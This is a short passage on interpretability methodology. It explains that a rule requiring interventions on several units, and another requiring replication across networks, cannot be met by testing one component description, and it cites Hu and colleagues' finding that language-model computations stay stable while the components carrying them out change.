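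Rule 4 requires intervening on several units and measuring how each one affects the others, so no test of a single description can satisfy it. Rule 5 requires repeating the tests in other networks. Hu and colleagues cite research on language models in which the steps of a computation stayed much the same across training and model size, while the components that carried them out changed. A description of one component could therefore fail in another model that performs the same computation.
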